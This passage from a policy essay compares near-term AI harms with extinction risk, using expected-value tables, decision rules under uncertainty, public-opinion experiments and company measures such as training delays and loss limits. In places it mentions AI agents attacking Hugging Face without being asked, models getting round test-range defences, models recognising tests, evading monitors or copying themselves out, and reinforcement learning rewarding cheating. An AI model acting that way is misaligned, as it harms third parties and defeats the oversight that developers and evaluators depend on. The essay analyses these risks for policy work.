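The size of the epidemic matters a great deal, and the survey set only a minimum of 100,000 deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The table applies the same cut of 1.1 percentage points to each of these sizes.

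| Deaths in the epidemic | Average lives saved per year | Cut in annual extinction risk that saves as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 1.3 in 10 million |
| 2.5 million | 27,500 | 3.4 in a million |
| 10 million | 110,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |

A measure against extinction that does much better than the safeguards in the first row could do much worse in the last. Righetti's own estimates are just as sensitive. His model estimates how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people would die. If AI could guide people through both the laboratory work and the planning, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But the 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven outside reviewers gave a median of 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

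Counting future generations moves the ranking in the other direction. If humanity's whole future counts for ten times as much as everyone alive today, extinction is equivalent to losing about 90 billion lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1.2 in 100 million then matches the 1,100 lives. If each of Bostrom's 10^16 possible future people counts as much as a living person, a reduction of about one in nine trillion matches them. An epidemic that humanity survives has no comparable effect on these totals, so its size matters less as one gives more weight to the future.

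Each measure might also fail. Safeguards with an 80% chance of working would save 880 lives a year on average in the first row of the table. A research programme with a 1% chance of reducing annual extinction risk by one in 100,000 would save 0.01 × 0.00001 × 8.2 billion = 820 lives a year on average, almost the same number. If its chance of success were 10%, it would save 8,200 lives, far more than the safeguards; at 0.1% it would save only 82. Nobody has a good way to tell which of these three chances is right for research on a problem that has never been solved. The programme might also increase the risk, for instance by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner, and an equal chance of increasing it by the same amount would cancel the whole benefit.

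Cyberattacks can be included in this comparison only by putting a dollar value on lives. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts predicted that people would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. At Righetti's rate, the extra $24 billion is equivalent to about 2,900 lives, more than the 1,100 in the epidemic example. Some people will reject this result on moral grounds because most of the victims would lose only money, and better forecasts wouldn't resolve that objection.

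### Probabilities that nobody can check

An extinction risk of 1.3 in 10 million a year means one extinction in about 7.5 million years on average, roughly 25 times as long as our species has existed. No government could observe whether its policy had reduced the risk by that much.

The epidemic forecasts are hard to check too. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 96% if it is 0.4%, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence about which figure was right. But researchers can test parts of the route to an epidemic, such as how much AI helps novices in a laboratory or how many dangerous DNA orders a supplier catches. There are fewer such tests for extinction, and it is less clear what their results would imply.

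In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both short-term events and long-term threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions that had answers by 2025 and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their beliefs about existential risk. Relying on the best short-term forecasters would therefore not have settled the disagreement about existential risk.

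Both groups had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but a system that is good at mathematics might still be easy to control.

Estimates also differ widely. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The people Parry and colleagues surveyed about epidemics disagreed even more. Before they saw the laboratory results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed afterwards, but agreement among forecasters who have read one another's answers doesn't prove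 that they are right.

When experts disagree this much, the combined estimate can depend heavily on how researchers calculate it. If three experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%, roughly 34 times as high. Saeri and colleagues report means from their Delphi study, while the epidemic and extinction figures here are medians. Comparing their means with these medians would therefore exaggerate the difference between the risks, even if the two groups of experts held the same views.

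When the stakes are this large, expected value can also be used to justify almost any project. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk is worth 10,000 lives, so it outranks safeguards that save 1,100 people a year. A project's backers could claim an effect that small, and nobody could disprove it. One response is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, but any minimum is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Most people who put existential risk first avoid this problem by arguing that the risk is at least several percent, so their case depends on whether that estimate is credible.

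### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities or can't list everything that might happen. A government can still choose by using one of several rules. The example below uses invented losses for three budgets in two possible worlds, one where AI poses a serious risk of extinction and one where it doesn't.

| Budget | Loss if the extinction risk is negligible | Loss if it is serious |
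|---|---|---|
| Everything on near-term harms | 10 | 100 |
| Half on each | 14 | 60 |
| Everything on extinction | 30 | 50 |

Under a worst-case rule, the government chooses the budget whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are 100, 60 and 50, so it spends everything on preventing extinction. The rule needs no probabilities, which is why it appeals to people who fear an irreversible disaster. But the government would make the same choice even if the serious world had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. The rule also gives no guidance when every option could end in extinction. For example, halting AI development might let a reckless government build powerful AI first, while continuing might lead to a loss of control.

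Another rule is to keep the greatest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is the difference between a budget's loss and the smallest loss the government could have had in the same world. Spending everything on near-term harms leads to a regret of 0 in one world and 50 in the other. Spending everything on preventing extinction leads to regrets of 20 and 0, and splitting the money leads to regrets of 4 and 10. A government following this rule splits the money, because its regret is then at most 10.

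The split also has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of the serious world is between about 9% and 62%. A government unsure whether that chance is 15% or 50% doesn't need to decide, because both estimates lead to the same budget. Analysts call such an option robust. The split is robust here because the first half of the money provides most of the benefit against either danger. If work on extinction achieved nothing until it received the full budget, splitting the money would be much less attractive.

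Some regulators instead set a maximum tolerable risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many existing frameworks, and they cite American guidelines on dam safety. The comparison is reasonable as a call for action, but engineers know much more about how dams fail than anyone knows about how AI could cause a catastrophe. A tolerance limit also doesn't help a government choose between two risks that both exceed it, as 18 of the 24 risks in the Delphi study did.

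It is often more practical to ask how well a measure would have to work to be worth its cost. If DNA screening cost $500 million a year and a life were worth $10 million, screening would need to save an average of 50 lives a year. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, it would have to reduce the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points. The experts expected a whole package of safeguards to reduce the risk by 17 times as much, so the government could fund screening without knowing the exact risk, provided that screening contributed at least one-seventeenth of that reduction.

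The same $500 million spent on preventing extinction would break even if it cut the annual risk by about 6 in a billion. That reduction seems very small, and anyone who puts the annual risk at 1% will expect useful work to exceed it easily. A sceptic can answer that the programme may have no effect, and no measurement could show who is right. The calculation is still helpful because it shows that supporters need to explain how the programme would reduce the risk, as well as argue that the risk is high.

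### Dark speculation

These methods cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more dangers and quantify them. It starts from a US terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed imaginary attack. Because the attack is described in detail, insurers can work out which buildings they cover and how many people would need medical care.

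For AI, one team would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the decisions that led to it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The organisers would combine these estimates with evidence from real incidents, publish everything and start again with a new story. They would stop when another round seemed likely to cost more than it was worth.

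Carpenter and colleagues model how much expected loss an analyst misses by relying only on past events. If an imagined disaster has an annual frequency λ and an average loss ξ, and the analyst has a chance π of noticing it anyway, she underestimates the expected annual loss by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For a disaster with a 1% chance each year and a loss of $200 billion, an analyst with a 25% chance of noticing it would leave out an average of 0.75 × 0.01 × $200 billion = $1.5 billion a year.

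Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to prevent the opposite mistake, which is overestimating the probability of a disaster because the story about it is vivid. The writers may also become attached to their story, but underwriters who didn't write it can decide that its probability is close to zero. The stories could also be useful when the estimates are poor, because a story that identifies the decision the disaster depends on also shows where someone could intervene.

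The proposal's main weakness is that the underwriters would never learn whether they had been right about an event that didn't happen. The model allows for errors but assumes they average out to zero. If all the underwriters come from the same profession and share a blind spot, more rounds will make them more confident without making them more accurate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have imagined many disasters may underestimate those they haven't imagined. They think the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

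The method suits some risks much better than others. It could help a government compare a large cyberattack with an epidemic, since underwriters have experience with damage to businesses and with deaths. It excludes slow changes by design, so it would miss a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. It could describe a path to extinction and perhaps show how to block it, but underwriters have no special knowledge of how to value the loss of all future generations.

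## Does work on one kind of risk help or hinder work on the other?

Incident reporting and better security reduce both near-term and existential risks from AI. Filters that block weapons advice do little about a system that people can't control, and a few measures reduce one danger but increase another. Talk of extinction doesn't seem to make the public care less about present harms, but work on the two kinds of risk may still compete for money, staff and lawmakers' time.

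### The distraction claim

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a Washington Post article a week later quoted critics who thought people worried about extinction were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. The critics treat attention as scarce. A minister who spends a summit discussing runaway AI has less time for software that discriminates against job applicants. Some add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, because regulators who are busy with hypothetical systems leave existing products alone.

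People who put existential risk first have the opposite worry. They fear that once a government has dealt with present misuse, such as weapons advice from AI and attacks on hospital computers, it may wrongly think it has dealt with AI's risks in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for a race to superintelligence.

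### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

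Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In two of the experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could be due to chance. Whichever headlines people had read, they thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

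In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the impact people expected from immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

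The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming articles doesn't make people less concerned about present harms. They can't show what months of such coverage would do, and they took place two years before AI researchers' public warnings in autumn 2026. The rating scales also let people worry more about everything at once, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes made a narrower claim than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

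Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners against extinction risk might therefore gain from publicity about nearer harms, but someone who worries about losing her job to AI won't necessarily support tests for misaligned agents.

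### Staff and legislation

Staffing decisions are more direct evidence than opinions of whether the two kinds of work compete. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Safeguards work deals mostly with misuse, and alignment work deals mostly with loss of control, so at Anthropic both kinds of safety work could grow at the expense of capability research. This is only one company, and the total doesn't show how many people went to each kind of work.

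Work on the two kinds of risk competes more obviously in legislation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI but sees room for Congress to override state laws on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety. A bill that overrode those laws in return for strong frontier rules would give up some protection against present harms to gain protection against catastrophe. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have made roughly the opposite trade, since it overrode state laws on frontier AI and left those on child safety in place.

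### Which measures reduce which risks

| Measure | Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Unrequested actions by today's agents | Loss of control to much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Finds dangerous abilities | Finds bad behaviour, if the tests look for it | Helps less if the model can recognise a test |
| Incident reporting | Warns other targets | Shows developers what to fix | Helps only while people can still respond |
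| Security of model weights | Prevents theft | Does little | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Misuse filters | Block dangerous help | Do little | Do almost nothing |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Limit the damage from a hijacked agent | Limit the damage from any mistake | Help until the agent finds a gap |
| Slower development | Gives more time to prepare, but delays defenders' tools | Gives more time to fix training | Gives more time for alignment research |

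A filter against weapons advice checks what a person asks and what the model answers. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so such a filter would have found no dangerous request to block. Filters that check an agent's actions, like those that caught the Mythos 5 attack in Anthropic's transcripts, are more useful in such cases. Weapons filters can still reduce existential risk, because a person might use a model to start a pandemic that humanity does not survive.

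Incident reporting is useful whether or not a person intended the harm. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems before it knew whose agent it was, and other companies could have used the warning without knowing whose it was. Disclosure can also lead other developers to check their own records, as OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do in July. However, people can't learn from an incident that no one survives.

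Anyone who steals a model's weights, or parameters, can run it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting the weights keeps the model away from criminals and hostile governments. One such protection, limiting how much data can leave the company, also makes it harder for an agent to copy itself to outside computers. It doesn't stop an agent from using access the developer gave it to do damage inside the company.

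Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do through either carelessness or misalignment. An agent that can't delete the live database won't delete it by mistake or on purpose. But permissions don't stop a criminal who runs his own agent, because he sets them himself. A much more capable agent might also get round its limits, as the models that solved the Zero Energy range got round the defences there.

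Outside testing can cover all these risks, and the White House accord already calls on companies to get independent audits. Amodei wants a law that requires testing by the government or licensed organisations, publication of serious incidents, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland (2026) supports all three in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, although he thinks Amodei greatly underestimates how long AI development must slow down. Their agreement suggests that people can support testing without agreeing on how likely extinction is. They may still disagree about what to test, because time spent on virology leaves evaluators less time to find out whether the model deceives its monitors.

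### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident prompted the decision, and he said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

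Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic could keep improving its methods through smaller-scale research while the large training run was delayed. Amodei expected this to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

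That estimate of a few days leaves out some of what the delay might achieve. If 100 people spend the six weeks on security and alignment, they do more than eleven years of one person's work before the next model exists. Protecting that model's weights would immediately help prevent theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which addresses a near-term risk. Progress on alignment, however, depends mostly on whether the work produces methods that will hold for more capable systems, and a few extra days are unlikely to decide that.

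A recurring wait could have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies keep up the waits for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

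Gould and Bostock (2026) reached a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock based their estimates on the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. It does suggest that the proposal would gain much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

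In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when the driver should stop. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

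### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would first have to show adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

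The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss, and lower is better.

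Loss has some advantages as a warning sign. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that lower loss has accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A limit might therefore slow the growth of hacking ability as well as the approach of superintelligence. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

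Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But he also explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

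A limit on loss alone could make misalignment worse, because companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating. They could also use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check the results. His objections seem decisive against using loss as the only limit, but companies could still use it as one of several.

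### When the measures conflict

Defenders need capable models early to find software flaws before criminals do. Suppose defenders get a model in January and criminals get an equally capable open-weight one in September, giving defenders an eight-month head start. If the developer first spends two months studying the model's alignment, and open-weight developers don't slow down, that head start shrinks to six months. The extra testing makes an uncontrolled system less likely, but it also leaves more hospitals open to attack.

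Restricted release, as with Claude Mythos Preview, eases this conflict because selected defenders can start work before the public has access. It doesn't help if the developer delays training, because defenders then have no model to use. Restricted release also lets one company decide who gets the most powerful tools, and a small clinic is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, has long defended open models for a similar reason. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem", and that spreading the ability to build AI systems could reduce the imbalance of power. But criminals can also use open models, and nobody can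 withdraw a model once it is released. Ball accepts that open models might turn out to be a bad idea. A permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, so restricting access to models could reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

### When smaller harms add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of risk are clearly separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually weakens a society through many connected harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. Eventually, a shock the society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

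If this is right, work on present harms is also work on existential risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) gives the idea some support. It followed an 18-month project on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and concluded that AI changes how fast existing dangers grow and how they interact. For instance, a cyberattack on hospitals would do far more damage during an epidemic.

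The argument holds only if harms build up faster than people repair them. Suppose a country's ability to cope with shocks starts at a score of 100. If AI lowers the score by five points a year and repairs restore four, the score falls to 50 after fifty years. If repairs restore all five, it never declines. Societies have recovered from wars and epidemics, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why repairs would fail this time and why the collapse would be permanent. The theory is also a poor guide to priorities, because almost any harm could contribute to the accumulation.

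### Measures worth taking on any forecast

Ball combines the two agendas differently. In the September 2025 interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90% but thought it was too early for ambitious regulation. He worries that early rules are hard to undo. Lawmakers might guard against rogue AI when the greater danger was concentrated power, or make it harder to build the open systems that could counter that power. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported another, SB 53, the following year, after new reasoning models had impressed him.

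In the meantime, Ball favours "robust" measures that people are unlikely to regret whichever forecast proves right. A developer needs similar techniques to stop a model from encouraging a suicidal teenager and to stop it from helping with a biological weapon. Ball also supports DNA screening, though he knows it is imperfect. If suppliers screened only orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), a buyer could order pieces of 49 from several of them and join the pieces together. He would rely on intelligence agencies and outbreak monitoring to catch some of what screening missed, because trying to stop every attacker would require massive government intrusion into private life.

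This approach works well for measures that are cheap and useful against several dangers. It suits slower development much less well, because slowing down would be extremely valuable if Lifland's fears are justified and a great sacrifice if they aren't. A government that adopted only measures nobody would regret would probably never pause AI research, even if only a pause could prevent a catastrophe. Waiting can also be hard to undo if companies meanwhile build systems that people can no longer withdraw.
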